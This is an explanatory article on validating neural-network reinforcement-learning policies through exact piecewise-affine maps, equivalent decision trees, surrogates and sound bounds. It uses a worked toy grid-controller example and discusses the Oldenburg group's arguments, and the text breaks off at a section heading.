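# Exact and approximate input-output maps of neural network policies, and the detection of rare harmful behaviour

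## Learned policies as functions, and what it means to validate one

A policy is the function by which an agent chooses an action from what it observes. In modern reinforcement learning, that function is usually a neural network, whose rules are a long list of numbers produced by training rather than written by a person. An engineer who wants such an agent to control a generator needs to know what it will do on untested inputs. Some researchers hold that this requires working out the complete function from inputs to outputs exactly. Others think that a simpler copy of the network, guaranteed bounds on its outputs, or a determined search for failures is enough and takes much less effort.

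### Reinforcement learning and the policy

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance. Researchers model this as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected discounted sum of rewards.

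In *Analyzing Exact Output Regions of Reinforcement Learning Policy Neural Networks*, Logemann and Veith describe a small example from the power grid. Their agent observes the voltages at ten buses (the nodes of a distribution grid) and sets how much active and reactive power a solar inverter feeds in. Its task is to keep the voltages close to their nominal value.

The reward depends only on what the agent did in situations that came up during training. But the network has an output for every input, including combinations of voltages that never came up. Once training stops and the weights are fixed, the policy is a mathematical function and can be analysed like any other.

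This is strictly true only for agents without memory. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) separates stateless agents, whose policies are feedforward networks, from stateful agents, whose recurrent networks carry information over from earlier steps. The current observation alone determines a stateless agent's output. If the network outputs a probability for each possible action, the agents in the review take the most probable one. From here on, "policy" means a stateless, feedforward policy.

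### Why a ReLU network is affine in pieces

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the numbers coming in by its weights, adds them up together with a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the result. With h⁰ = x for the input, and one weight matrix W and bias vector b per layer, the L hidden layers compute

hˡ = r(Wˡ hˡ⁻¹ + bˡ), for l = 1, …, L,

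and the last layer gives the output f(x) = Wᴸ⁺¹ hᴸ + bᴸ⁺¹. The activation function r is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU: r(u) = max(0, u). It passes positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, give it as the most commonly used activation function today. They call a ReLU active when its output is positive and inactive when its output is zero.

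Without r, any number of layers would reduce to one matrix and one vector, because an affine function (a linear function plus a constant) of an affine function is also affine. The ReLU prevents this, but the network remains tractable in principle because each ReLU either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged.

A neuron that is on passes its sum through unchanged, and one that is off contributes nothing, so fixing which neurons are on makes the network an affine function of its input. A first-layer neuron is on when a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds some number. This is a linear inequality, which divides the input space in two along a flat boundary. Once the first-layer states are fixed, the sum entering a second-layer neuron is also an affine function of the input, so its condition is a linear inequality too, and the same holds for every later layer. The inputs that produce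 the same on/off setting across all neurons therefore satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities, so they form a convex set, which is an interval, a polygon, or the equivalent in more dimensions. A network with N neurons has at most 2ᴺ settings, so there are finitely many such sets.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through a network with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of three neurons each. The first layer receives x, y and −y. When its first two neurons are on and the third is off, x and y are both positive, and the second layer receives y − x, y and 0. If the first two neurons of the second layer are also on and the third is off, then y > x. The output layer subtracts the second of these values from the first, and (y − x) − y leaves −x. The network therefore computes −x throughout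 the wedge where x > 0 and y > x. The six neurons have 64 possible on-off combinations, but only seven of them occur.

A *linear region* is a set of inputs that switch the same neurons on and off. ("Affine region" would be more correct, because of the biases, but is rarely used.) Stargalla and his co-authors found six non-equivalent definitions in the literature. Some depend on which neurons are on, as here, and others only on the function, so that two neighbouring sets with different active neurons but the same formula count as one region. The number of regions in the same network can therefore differ between definitions.

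An *exact map* of a network is the complete list of its linear regions with the affine function that holds on each. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write a ReLU policy in this form:

f(x) = Σₖ 1ₖ(x) · (Wₖ x + bₖ).

The sum runs over the regions. The factor 1ₖ(x) is 1 if x lies in region k and 0 otherwise, so only one term remains for any input. The matrix Wₖ is the product of the network's weight matrices, with the columns that belong to inactive neurons set to zero. The map is exactly the same function as the network. One can also store the map as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) gives a construction whose tree equals the network at every input.

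### The example network

A network small enough to check by hand helps in comparing methods. It has one input x between 0 and 1, say a scaled sensor reading, and one hidden layer of three neurons:

f(x) = 1 − 4000 · [r(x − 0.700) − 2r(x − 0.7005) + r(x − 0.701)].

A positive or zero output keeps a generator connected to the grid, and a negative output disconnects it. Suppose the generator should stay connected at every reading. The network is a hand-made illustration, and it is not evidence that a training run would produce anything like it.

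Below 0.700 all three neurons are off and the output is 1. Just above 0.700 the first neuron switches on, and the output drops with a slope of −4000. At 0.7005 it has fallen by 4000 × 0.0005 = 2, to −1. There the second neuron switches on with twice the weight and the opposite sign, which turns the slope to +4000 and brings the output back to 1 at 0.701. The third neuron then cancels what is left of the slope, and the output stays at 1 for good. The exact map has four rows:

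| Inputs | Active neurons | Output f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.700 | none | 1 |
| 0.700 < x ≤ 0.7005 | first | 2801 − 4000x |
| 0.7005 < x ≤ 0.701 | first and second | 4000x − 2803 |
| 0.701 < x ≤ 1 | all three | 1 |

Anyone with the table can find the dangerous inputs using school algebra. In the second row the output is negative when x > 0.70025, and in the third row when x < 0.70075. The network disconnects the generator only when x is between those two values. This interval is 0.0005 wide, or 0.05% of the inputs.

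The dangerous interval covers half of one linear region and half of the next. In general, the switches mark where the formula changes, but the action can change inside a region, wherever the formula crosses zero (or, with several possible actions, wherever one action's score overtakes another's). So a list of regions without their functions would be of little use to a safety engineer.

### Validation as a claim about every permitted input

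Validating a policy, in the strict sense, means establishing that no permitted observation leads to an unsafe action. For a network f, a set X of permitted inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs, this claim holds if f(x) lies outside Y for every x in X. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) says, equivalently, that a violation exists exactly when some x in X has its output in Y. Its example is a robot that navigates by lidar, a laser range sensor, and can go forward, left or right. X contains the readings the robot could get, allowing for sensor noise, when an obstacle stands directly ahead, and the unsafe output is "forward".

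People have to supply both sets, since neither follows from the network. X is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. Logemann and Veith use such limits for a standard training task in which a car must climb out of a valley. The car's position runs from −1.2 to 0.6 and its velocity from −0.07 to 0.07. For the example network, X is the interval from 0 to 1, Y is the set of negative numbers, and the claim is false.

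A single bad input refutes a claim about every member of a set X, as the reading 0.7005 does for the example network. But if X contains infinitely many inputs, no finite number of good ones proves the claim unless something is known about how the function behaves between them. This is the difficulty with simulation. The University of Oldenburg's *Adversarial Resilience Learning* page, from the research group to which Logemann and Veith belong, notes that an agent that did well in simulation may have learned a sensible strategy or may have been lucky in the situations the simulation offered.

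An engineer might also want more than a yes-or-no verdict. Marzari and his co-authors therefore define the larger task of computing the full set of inputs in X whose outputs fall in Y. This set is the *unsafe preimage*, and a connected part of it is a *harmful region*. The example network has one harmful region, the interval between 0.70025 and 0.70075. Validation succeeds exactly when the unsafe preimage is empty.

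The definition is stricter than necessary for an operator who would accept one failure in a billion decisions. It is also incomplete, because it covers only single decisions. A real agent works in a closed loop, where each action changes the next observation, and a series of individually permissible actions can still end badly.

### Three things called approximate

Researchers use "approximate" to describe test runs, imitations of the network and guaranteed bounds. These fail in different ways, and only guaranteed bounds support a statement about every input.

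In a *test run*, somebody feeds inputs to the real network, or lets the agent act in a simulator, and observes the results. Each result shows the network's true output, but the test covers only some of the possible inputs. For instance, the example network outputs 1 at all 1,001 of the inputs 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1, so a test at those points misses the dip between 0.700 and 0.701. Mazouni and colleagues review several more sophisticated tests, including genetic algorithms that generate new test cases from the most promising old ones. These are better at finding failures, but finding none doesn't rule out failures on untested inputs. Statistical methods can use a set of random runs to estimate, with a margin of error, only how often the agent fails.

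A *surrogate* is a simpler model, often a decision tree, fitted to imitate the network on sampled inputs. It is usually judged by its *fidelity*, the share of test inputs on which it gives the same action as the network. A tree fitted to those 1,001 readings would have a single leaf, "stay connected". Its fidelity would be 100% on the sample and 99.95% over the whole interval, but the inputs it got wrong would be exactly the ones that matter. Logemann and Veith object that a tree built from an agent's recorded behaviour can only cover what the agent has done so far. With a surrogate, the function itself is approximate, so a property proved of the surrogate may not hold for the network.

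A *sound bound* is a computed set that is guaranteed to contain every output the network can give on a set of inputs, and may contain others. The simplest way to compute one is to pass intervals through the network instead of numbers. For x between 0 and 1, the three ReLU terms of the example network lie between 0 and 0.3, between 0 and 0.2995, and between 0 and 0.299. Combining the worst cases, as though the three terms could vary independently, gives an output range of −2395 to 2397. The true range is −1 to 1, so the bound is very loose, but it is still sound, and it correctly does not certify the network. For x between 0 and 0.5, all three terms are zero and the bound is exactly 1, which proves half of the input space safe without sampling.

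A sound bound can err only by including outputs that the policy never produces. If the computed set contains no unsafe output, neither does the real one, a principle that Mazouni and colleagues state for over-approximations in general. If every output in the computed set is unsafe, the violation is certain. If the set contains both safe and unsafe outputs, as it does over the full interval here, the result is inconclusive until someone computes a tighter bound or divides the inputs into smaller pieces. A loose bound can therefore leave the engineer without an answer, but it never gives false reassurance, which both test runs and surrogates can do.

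### Two kinds of rarity

Hidden harmful regions are described as rare in two senses, and the difference is important. A region may take up a small share of the input space, or it may have a small *visit probability*, the chance that an agent in use meets an input in that region. Researchers use both measures. Mazouni and colleagues describe a tool, ProVe, that reports a violation rate, the percentage of the input area on which the policy breaks a rule. Marzari and colleagues refer to the "size or probability mass" of unsafe regions, which covers both measures.

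The solar inverter of Logemann and Veith shows how small a share of its permitted inputs a policy can visit. Each of the ten input voltages may lie between 0.8 and 1.2 times its nominal value, but in the run they plot, about a day and a half of simulated time, all ten stay between 1.03 and 1.11. That is a fifth of the permitted range for each voltage, so the ten together stay within (1/5)^10, or about one ten-millionth, of the permitted space. The visited points fill even less than this, since the voltages rise and fall together. A harmful region could therefore occupy almost all of the permitted inputs and never appear in the plotted run. The exact map they computed for the controller has two regions, and almost all of the simulated observations fall in one of them. However, they report restricting the inputs to the box spanned by the visited points, so the map does not cover the rest of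 the permitted space either.

The example network can illustrate the opposite case. Its harmful region is only 0.05% of the inputs, but if the reading in the plant hovers around 0.7005, the agent is in that region most of the time, and testing will reveal the harm on the first afternoon. If the reading never rises above 0.6, the visit probability is zero and the dip does no harm as long as the plant doesn't change. If all readings from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the visit probability equals the region's share of the inputs. Under an uneven distribution, the two would be equal only by coincidence.

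The share of the input space depends on the network and the choice of X, and an engineer can compute it without running the agent. The visit probability also depends on the environment and the policy, because the agent's actions affect what it observes next. It can change when the agent moves from the simulator to a real grid, or when an attacker gains some control over the readings.

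## The view that only an exact map can validate an agent

The most explicit demand for exact maps comes from Eric Veith's research group at the University of Oldenburg, which trains agents to run power grids. Torben Logemann, a member of the group, developed NN2EQCDT, an algorithm that turns a policy network into an exactly equivalent decision tree. Logemann and Veith hold that operators cannot take responsibility for an unknown control system that nobody can validate, especially in critical infrastructure. They call exact analysis of the network "necessary" for understanding the strategy an agent has learned.

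### Unknown unknown strategies

In the University of Oldenburg's *Putting smart agents through their paces*, Veith argues that modern grids face too many influences, many of them unknown to the people who built the grids, for conventional software to be ready for all of them. His group therefore trains a learning agent to operate a simulated grid while a second agent, its "evil twin", tries to destabilise the grid with cyberattacks, extreme weather or sudden surges in demand. The inspiration is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after playing a huge number of games against a copy of itself and finding strategies that no human player knew.

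This makes validation awkward, because the operator wants an agent that finds strategies nobody has thought of, and so can't list in advance which strategies to check for. In his master's thesis, *Explainability of power grid attack strategies learned by Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Logemann (2023) writes of "unknown unknown strategies". An unknown unknown strategy is one that nobody has asked about because nobody suspects it exists. A known unknown is a question that somebody has asked but not yet answered, such as what the agent does when one voltage sensor fails. Logemann applied his algorithm to a trained attacker agent, and he concludes that one can make sure a policy network has learned no unknown unknown strategies.

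Veith says that agents sometimes learn strategies that make little sense because of a statistical anomaly in the training data. For example, if every simulated storm happened at night, an agent that receives the time of day as an input might learn to respond to the hour and ignore the wind. It would then do well in the simulator but badly in a daytime storm.

Veith also considers it hardly feasible at present to test an agent on a real grid, which leaves the group with simulation. According to the University of Oldenburg's page on the group, even large simulations leave some doubt, especially once the agent moves to a different environment. Logemann also rejects learning algorithms that are safe by design and approximate models that people can read afterwards, because he thinks each gives up too much learning power or explainability.

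### The argument step by step

Put together, these claims make an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. A safety claim about a controller covers every input that the controller may receive.
2. Simulated runs, and surrogates fitted to them, cover only what the agent has done so far.
3. Training may leave strategies in inputs that the agent seldom meets.
4. A single occurrence of a harmful strategy may be very costly.
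5. An operator must therefore know the network's whole function before putting it to use.

The first premise is a definition, so no experiment could refute it. An operator can still reject it and accept a low failure rate. Logemann and Veith do not accept one, at least for voltage control, where they say violations of the permitted voltage band must never occur. This is a demanding standard. Control rooms already depend on people, though nobody has a complete map of what a human operator would do in every situation.

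Premise 2 is close to a point of logic, with one exception. Samples can establish something about every input, but only if an engineer also knows something about how the function behaves between them, such as a limit on its slope. Suppose an engineer knew that the slope of the example network never exceeds 4000 in either direction. An output of 1 at some reading would then rule out a negative output within 0.00025 on either side, because the output can change by at most 4000 × 0.00025 = 1 over that distance. Two thousand readings, spaced 0.0005 apart and starting at 0.00025, would cover the whole interval, and if all of them returned 1, the engineer would have proved the network safe. In fact the readings 0.70025 and 0.70075 return 0, so the proof fails at exactly the edges of the harmful region.

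The third premise is empirical, and most of the argument's force depends on it. The word "may" makes it hard to deny, but experiments on trained agents are needed to find out whether, and how often, training produces harmful regions that tests miss. The hand-made example network can't settle this. Veith's remark about statistical anomalies is some support, but it doesn't establish that the resulting mistakes occur on rarely visited inputs, and mistakes on common inputs would show up in testing.

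Premise 4 is also empirical, and it is easy to believe for power grids. On 28 April 2025, overvoltage disconnected power stations across Spain and Portugal in a chain reaction, and electricity generation in both countries collapsed within seconds. No learned agent caused this, but the example network does make the mistake of disconnecting a generator at the wrong moment.

How much this drawback matters depends on how likely an agent is to visit a harmful region. The grid simulation of Logemann and Veith uses 15-minute steps, so an agent makes 35,040 decisions a year. If the chance of meeting a harmful region were one in a billion at each step, a single agent would meet it about once in 28,500 years. Ten thousand agents with the same network would together meet it about once in three years. An operator with one agent might therefore reasonably ignore the risk, but a manufacturer of ten thousand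 inverters could not.

That calculation also assumes that nobody is trying to produce the harmful inputs. The Oldenburg group has reason to doubt this, because it has trained attackers that learned to push voltages out of their permitted band by exploiting a weakness in how the grid uses its voltage regulators.

### From complete coverage to exactness

Even if all four premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion. They show that validation requires complete coverage, meaning a method whose result holds for every permitted input, but not that the method must reproduce the network's output at each of those inputs. Sound bounds give complete coverage without exactness, as when the interval calculation proved the lower half of the example network's inputs safe.

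A map can also be exact without covering every input. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm called RENTT that in theory gives a tree equal to the network at every input. The full tree would be too large to build, so their program creates branches only for the on-off patterns that occur in a given data set. On that data, the tree and the network agree up to machine precision. A new input with an unseen pattern reaches a missing branch, which somebody then has to add from the original network. Monke and colleagues say that removing only the impossible patterns would make the tree exact for unseen inputs as well, but would take much more memory and time.

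If RENTT builds its tree for the example network from the 1,001 readings spaced 0.001 apart, this kind of pruning leaves three of the four rows of the exact map. The reading 0.701 belongs to the third row, so the tree keeps the formula 4000x − 2803 and half of the harmful region. The second row contains none of the readings, so the tree loses the other half. With readings 0.002 apart, it would lose both rows. The tree built from the 1,001 readings still shows part of the harmful region, whereas a surrogate fitted to the same readings had a single leaf, "stay connected", and showed none of it. An exact formula holds throughout its region, so it can reveal a danger at inputs that nobody sampled.

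The case for exactness, as opposed to coverage, therefore needs another argument. The Oldenburg group's best one is probably that an exact map can reveal behaviour nobody thought to check for. An engineer using a sound bound has to say which outputs count as unsafe, but can read an exact map without any such question in mind and notice something odd. Logemann and Veith read the map for their solar inverter and found that, in the region containing almost all of the simulated observations, the voltage at the inverter's own bus has the largest weight in the output for reactive power. A simple conventional controller uses the same voltage, so the agent had learned something sensible, and they could see this without first proposing it as a hypothesis.

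But that map had two regions. Nobody reads through a map with a million regions. An engineer would have to search it by computer, and the search needs a description of what to look for. The search can therefore miss the unknown unknowns, and the engineer is using the exact map to answer the same sort of question as a bound. The exact map still has an advantage, since a bound can be too loose to settle the question. But this advantage is weaker than it seems, because other methods can also settle every such question, given enough time, without storing a map.

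The group also uses its trees to address catastrophic forgetting, in which agents that go on learning sometimes lose earlier skills. Veith's agent compares its current decisions with rules from earlier decision trees and can retrain on the old cases when they differ. An exact copy helps here because a disagreement with approximate rules could mean either that the agent had forgotten something or that the rules had been wrong from the start.

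### The faithfulness argument

Researchers in explainable AI reached a similar position because they worry about explanations that are clear but false. In the title of a 2019 article that Monke and colleagues cite, Cynthia Rudin urges readers to stop explaining black boxes where the stakes are high and to use interpretable models instead. The reasoning is that an explanation is wrong wherever it differs from the model, and a reader who has only the explanation can't tell where that is. Reporting high fidelity doesn't solve this, as the one-leaf tree for the example network showed. According to *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees*, finding a good measure of how closely a simplified model matches the original network is an open problem, though simplification can make formal verification easier.

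Rudin agrees with the Oldenburg group that an approximate explanation of a black box is not good enough for important decisions. But her remedy is to use a readable model for those decisions instead of a neural network, so no exact map of a network is needed.

Monke and colleagues used their trees to test how faithful common explanation methods are. These methods score each input by its importance to the output. LIME, for example, fits a simple model around one input, and SHAP divides the output among the inputs by a rule from game theory. Since the tree and the network are the same function on the data, a method should give the same scores for both, but often it did not. The relative differences for LIME and SHAP ranged from 14% to 277% on classification tasks and were typically between 2% and 58% on tasks with a numerical output. Monke and colleagues point out that some of the large percentages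 may arise because the average importance on those tasks is very small. The differences are still a concern for anyone who relies on these methods.

Monke and colleagues' comparison with known answers is less conclusive. They trained a network on the function 4x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, and their tree correctly gave the first input a slope of 4. Shapley Effects and SAGE, two methods that rate the inputs over a whole data set, scored that input 0.057 and 0.054. Monke and colleagues treat these scores as large underestimates, but neither has to equal the slope, because Shapley Effects measures how sensitive the output is to an input and SAGE measures how much the input helps prediction. All the methods ranked the three inputs in the same order. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that "importance" has several meanings, so their "ground truth" applies to only one of them.

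Exact maps can also be hard to read. Each question in one of these trees concerns a weighted sum of many inputs, and Monke and colleagues concede that the trees are too complex to understand directly, so they summarise them. One of their summaries, the global feature effect, is the average slope over all regions. The four regions of the example network have slopes of 0, −4000, 4000 and 0, which average to 0. An engineer who saw only this average would wrongly conclude that the sensor reading has no effect on the generator, even though the average was correctly calculated from an exact map.

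### The group's own fallback

In practice, the Oldenburg group does not rely on exact maps alone. *Imitation Game* (Veith, Logemann and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that contains both a learned policy and a conventional voltage controller. At each step, both propose settings for the grid. A discriminator then uses an internal model of the grid to predict how well each proposal would do, on a scale from 0 to 1, and chooses between them. In a simulation of 5,760 steps, this agent caused no violations of the grid rules, whereas an agent without the fallback caused several during training. Veith and colleagues describe these results as preliminary and say that the approach leads to guarantees of benign behaviour.

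"Guarantees" seems too strong for this. The result comes from a simulation, so the group's own second premise applies to it. The internal model also leaves out some of what happens on a real grid, including how other participants behave. The discriminator compares running averages to avoid switching back and forth too often. If the old average is y and the new score is u, the new average is y + (u − y)/t, where t sets how slowly the average moves. If t = 10 and a learned policy with an average of 0.9 suddenly proposes something with a predicted score of 0, its average falls only to 0.81. The discriminator would still choose it over a conventional controller with an average of 0.8, and the harmful proposal would go through. The fallback therefore protects the grid much less from a policy that is bad for a single step than from one that stays bad for a while.

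## How a network is turned into an exactly equivalent decision tree

Logemann's algorithm, NN2EQCDT, builds a decision tree from a trained network's weights and biases and the limits of its inputs. It never runs the agent, so the tree does not depend on which situations came up in simulation. The algorithm extends a construction from Aytekin's *Neural Networks Are Decision Trees* (2022). A ReLU neuron is either on or off, so a yes-or-no question about the input can replace it. Logemann added a way to limit the number of branches that no input can reach.

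### One question for each neuron

The tree begins with the first hidden layer. A neuron in that layer is on when a weighted sum of the inputs, plus a bias, is greater than zero, and this inequality becomes the question at a node. The first neuron's question goes at the root, the second neuron's question goes under both of its answers, and so on through the layer. By the end of the layer, each path through the tree has its own list of answers. Logemann and Veith write this list as a *slope vector* a, with a 1 for every yes and a 0 for every no. (A ReLU has slope 1 when it is on and slope 0 when it is off.)

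The second layer takes more work, because its neurons receive the outputs of the first layer, whereas the questions in the tree have to be about the original inputs. But along any one path the algorithm already knows which first-layer neurons are on. It can delete the others and multiply out what remains. This gives a pair of *effective matrices*, Ŵ and b̂, from which the sums entering a layer follow directly from the input x. The recursion is

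Ŵ¹ = W¹, b̂¹ = b¹,

Ŵˡ⁺¹ = Wˡ⁺¹ diag(aˡ) Ŵˡ,

b̂ˡ⁺¹ = Wˡ⁺¹ diag(aˡ) b̂ˡ + bˡ⁺¹.

Here aˡ holds the answers to the tests for layer l, and diag(aˡ) is the matrix with those answers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying Wˡ⁺¹ by diag(aˡ) sets the columns that belong to inactive neurons to zero. Neuron k of layer l is active exactly when entry k of Ŵˡx + b̂ˡ is positive, so the tree tests that inequality for the neuron on this path.

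*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) describes a very similar construction and gives a worked example with two inputs and three hidden neurons. At the input x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = −0.5, the first two neurons are off and the third outputs x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 1.2. The output neuron multiplies this by 1.2 and adds 1.4, giving 1.2x₁ − 0.12x₂ + 2.84. The tree and the network both give 3.5. The same formula holds for every input at which the first two neurons are off and the third is on.

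Two paths through the first layer leave different neurons on, so the same second-layer neuron usually gives different tests on different paths. The algorithm therefore stores the current matrices at the end of each path and grows a separate subtree there. After the last hidden layer, it applies the recursion once more and puts the resulting formula in the leaf, since there are no neurons left to test.

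For the solar inverter, the leaf formula is not quite the last step. The program that runs the agent puts the network's output through tanh, a smooth function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, then scales it and clips it to the limits of the inverter. The tree stops before all this. That does little harm to a safety analysis, since tanh always rises and a limit on the final setting therefore corresponds to a limit on the leaf formula. (The inverter's own balancing of active and reactive power comes later still, and somebody would have to analyse it separately.)

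### Dropping the branches that no input can reach

If every question could have either answer on every path, a network with N neurons would give a tree with 2ᴺ leaves. Many of these paths are impossible, such as one that requires a reading to be both below 0.700 and above 0.7005. Before NN2EQCDT adds a node, it checks whether any input within the allowed limits can satisfy the new inequality together with all the inequalities above it. If none can, it leaves out the node and everything below it. At the end, it removes questions that have only one possible answer.

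The first version of the algorithm used an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver for these checks, a general program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Logemann and Veith later switched to linear programming, which finds the best value of a linear quantity under linear inequalities and is comparatively fast. The checks have nothing to optimise, so they give the solver what they call a "fake" problem, minimising the constant 0, and look only at whether it finds a point that satisfies the inequalities.

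The same method can answer other questions about a leaf. An engineer can add a point's coordinates as a condition to check whether the leaf contains that point, or add a second leaf's inequalities to check whether the two leaves touch. The output is affine within a leaf, so "the output is negative" is also a linear inequality. She can add it and run the solver once more to check whether the leaf contains a dangerous input.

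There is a small complication, because the questions ask whether a sum is greater than zero, and linear programming can only handle "greater than or equal to". Suppose two neurons both switch on at 0.700. The path on which the first is off and the second is on requires x ≤ 0.700 and x > 0.700, which is impossible. With the second condition relaxed to x ≥ 0.700, the single point 0.700 satisfies both, and the branch seems to be possible. Logemann and Veith say that the case of equality needs a separate check. They also give a test that finds such flat regions. Written as a list, the inequalities are Ax ≤ b. One adds the same margin t to the left side of each line, limits t to at most 1, and asks the solver for the largest t:

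maximise t, subject to Ax + t ≤ b and t ≤ 1.

If the largest possible t is positive, the region has an interior. If it is negative, the region is empty, and if it is zero, the region is flat, like the single point above. For the contradictory path with x ≤ 0.700 and x ≥ 0.7005, the two constraints are x + t ≤ 0.700 and −x + t ≤ −0.7005. Adding them gives 2t ≤ −0.0005, so the largest t is −0.00025 and the region is empty.

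Rounding is a bigger concern than equality. Solvers for linear programs usually work with rounded numbers and tolerate tiny violations of the constraints. If such an error keeps an impossible branch, the tree is larger than it needs to be but still correct. If it removes a possible branch, which is most likely when the branch's region is very thin, the tree is wrong for the inputs on that branch. Many SMT solvers avoid this by calculating with exact fractions, so using the faster linear-program check may lose a little of the certainty that the tree is built to provide.

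### Why the tree and the network agree

The equivalence can be shown layer by layer. In the first layer, each question is whether the sum entering a neuron is positive, so the answers for an input x give the neurons' true on/off states. A ReLU's output is its incoming sum multiplied by 1 if the answer is yes and by 0 if it is no. The recursion does this multiplication and then applies the next layer's weights and bias, so the next questions are also about the network's true sums, and their answers give the true states. This continues down to the leaf, whose formula gives the network's output. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* states as a theorem that, for networks with one output neuron, the tree and the network produce the same output for any input.

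Each question has only one answer for a given input, so every input ends in exactly one leaf. Pruning does not change this for permitted inputs as long as the solver is right, because it removes only branches that no permitted input would take. If pruning uses the input limits, the tree equals the network inside those limits but may lack branches for inputs outside them.

The inputs that reach a leaf are those that satisfy every inequality on its path, and they form a convex polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon without dents. If an input lies exactly on a boundary, some neuron's sum is zero. The test is whether the sum is greater than zero, so the input takes the "no" branch. The "yes" branch would give the same output, because a ReLU with a sum of zero outputs zero whether we count it as on or off. In the example network, the formulas on either side of 0.7005 are 2801 − 4000x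 and 4000x − 2803, and both give −1 there.

### The example network as a tree

The three neurons of the example network all have an input weight of 1, with biases of −0.700, −0.7005 and −0.701. The output weights are −4000, 8000 and −4000, and the output bias is 1.

The root tests whether x > 0.700. If this is false, the second and third neurons must both be off, so the algorithm drops the branches where either is on, which removes three of the eight on/off patterns. If it is true, the second test, x > 0.7005, can be true or false. If the second test is false, the third neuron must be off, which removes a fourth pattern and leaves four.

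On the path where the first two neurons are on and the third is off, the slope vector is (1, 1, 0). The effective weight is −4000 + 8000 = 4000. The effective bias is −4000 × (−0.700) + 8000 × (−0.7005) + 1 = 2800 − 5604 + 1 = −2803. The leaf therefore holds 4000x − 2803, which is the third row of the exact map.

In this tree, the harmful region still lies inside two leaves, and an engineer has to work out where their formulas cross zero. Now add a second layer with a single neuron, s = r(f(x)), which passes on the old output when it is positive and gives zero otherwise. There are now four neurons and sixteen patterns. At the two outer leaves f(x) is always 1, so s can only be on. At the two inner leaves f(x) takes both signs, so the new question splits each of them, one at 0.70025 and the other at 0.70075. Six leaves result:

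| Inputs | Slope vector of the first layer | Neuron s | Output s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.700 | (0, 0, 0) | on | 1 |
| 0.700 < x < 0.70025 | (1, 0, 0) | on | 2801 − 4000x |
| 0.70025 ≤ x ≤ 0.7005 | (1, 0, 0) | off | 0 |
| 0.7005 < x ≤ 0.70075 | (1, 1, 0) | off | 0 |
| 0.70075 < x ≤ 0.701 | (1, 1, 0) | on | 4000x − 2803 |
| 0.701 < x ≤ 1 | (1, 1, 1) | on | 1 |

After the final clean-up, five questions are enough to reach these leaves, compared with fifteen in the full tree. Two leaves now cover the harmful region and contain only two other readings, 0.70025 and 0.70075. At both, the old output is exactly zero, which turns s off but leaves the generator connected. An engineer who took "s is off" to mean "harmful" would be wrong only at those two readings.

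The width of the dip does not affect the structure of the tree. If the three switching points were a thousand times closer together and the output weights a thousand times larger, the tree would still have five questions and six leaves, and two of the leaves would still be harmful. A test on a grid, however, would need readings a thousand times closer together to be sure of hitting the dip.

### Unpruned and merged trees

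Logemann and Veith say that the trees from Aytekin's original construction can grow very large. *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition* (2024) also uses a tree that accounts for all activation patterns, but uses it to break a policy into smaller policies, one for each node. A single hidden layer of d neurons gives 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1 smaller policies.

An unpruned tree is still equal to the network, since no input ever takes an impossible path, but it is easy to misread. The full tree for the first version of the example network has a leaf for the pattern in which only the second neuron is on, with the formula 8000x − 5603. The question at the root limits this leaf to readings of 0.700 or less, where the formula is always negative. An engineer checking the leaves for danger would see what looks like a fault covering 70% of the inputs, but no input reaches this leaf. Pruning, usually presented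 as a way to save memory, also removes false alarms like this one.

A tree can also contain the same formula several times. In *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023), Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues merge nodes that compute the same function. This turns the tree into a graph, where several paths can lead to one node. They call the result a typed affine decision structure. They obtain it by symbolic execution, a software analysis technique that runs a program on symbols instead of numbers and follows both branches at each condition. They also remove any question whose answer follows from earlier answers. Merging would reduce the six leaves in the table to four end points, because the outputs 1 and 0 each occur twice. This saves space, but an end point may no longer stand for a single convex region. For example, the end point for 1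 covers two separate intervals, one on each side of the dip.

The structures don't have a standard form, so two of them can look different and still represent the same function. Schlüter and colleagues therefore compare networks by subtracting one structure from the other. The result is also a structure, and the networks are equivalent if it is zero everywhere. Otherwise, the result gives the exact inputs at which they differ and by how much. Suppose somebody retrains the example network and the new version outputs 1 at every reading. Its difference from the old version is zero up to 0.700 and from 0.701 onwards, and it reaches 2 at 0.7005. An engineer could check whether the two ever differ by more than 0.1, and would find that they do at all readings between 0.700025 and 0.700975. This method would suit the Oldenburg group's concern about agents that forget old skills as they keep learning,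 because it finds every change in the policy, including changes on inputs that nobody thought to retest.

### Networks that pick the highest-scoring action

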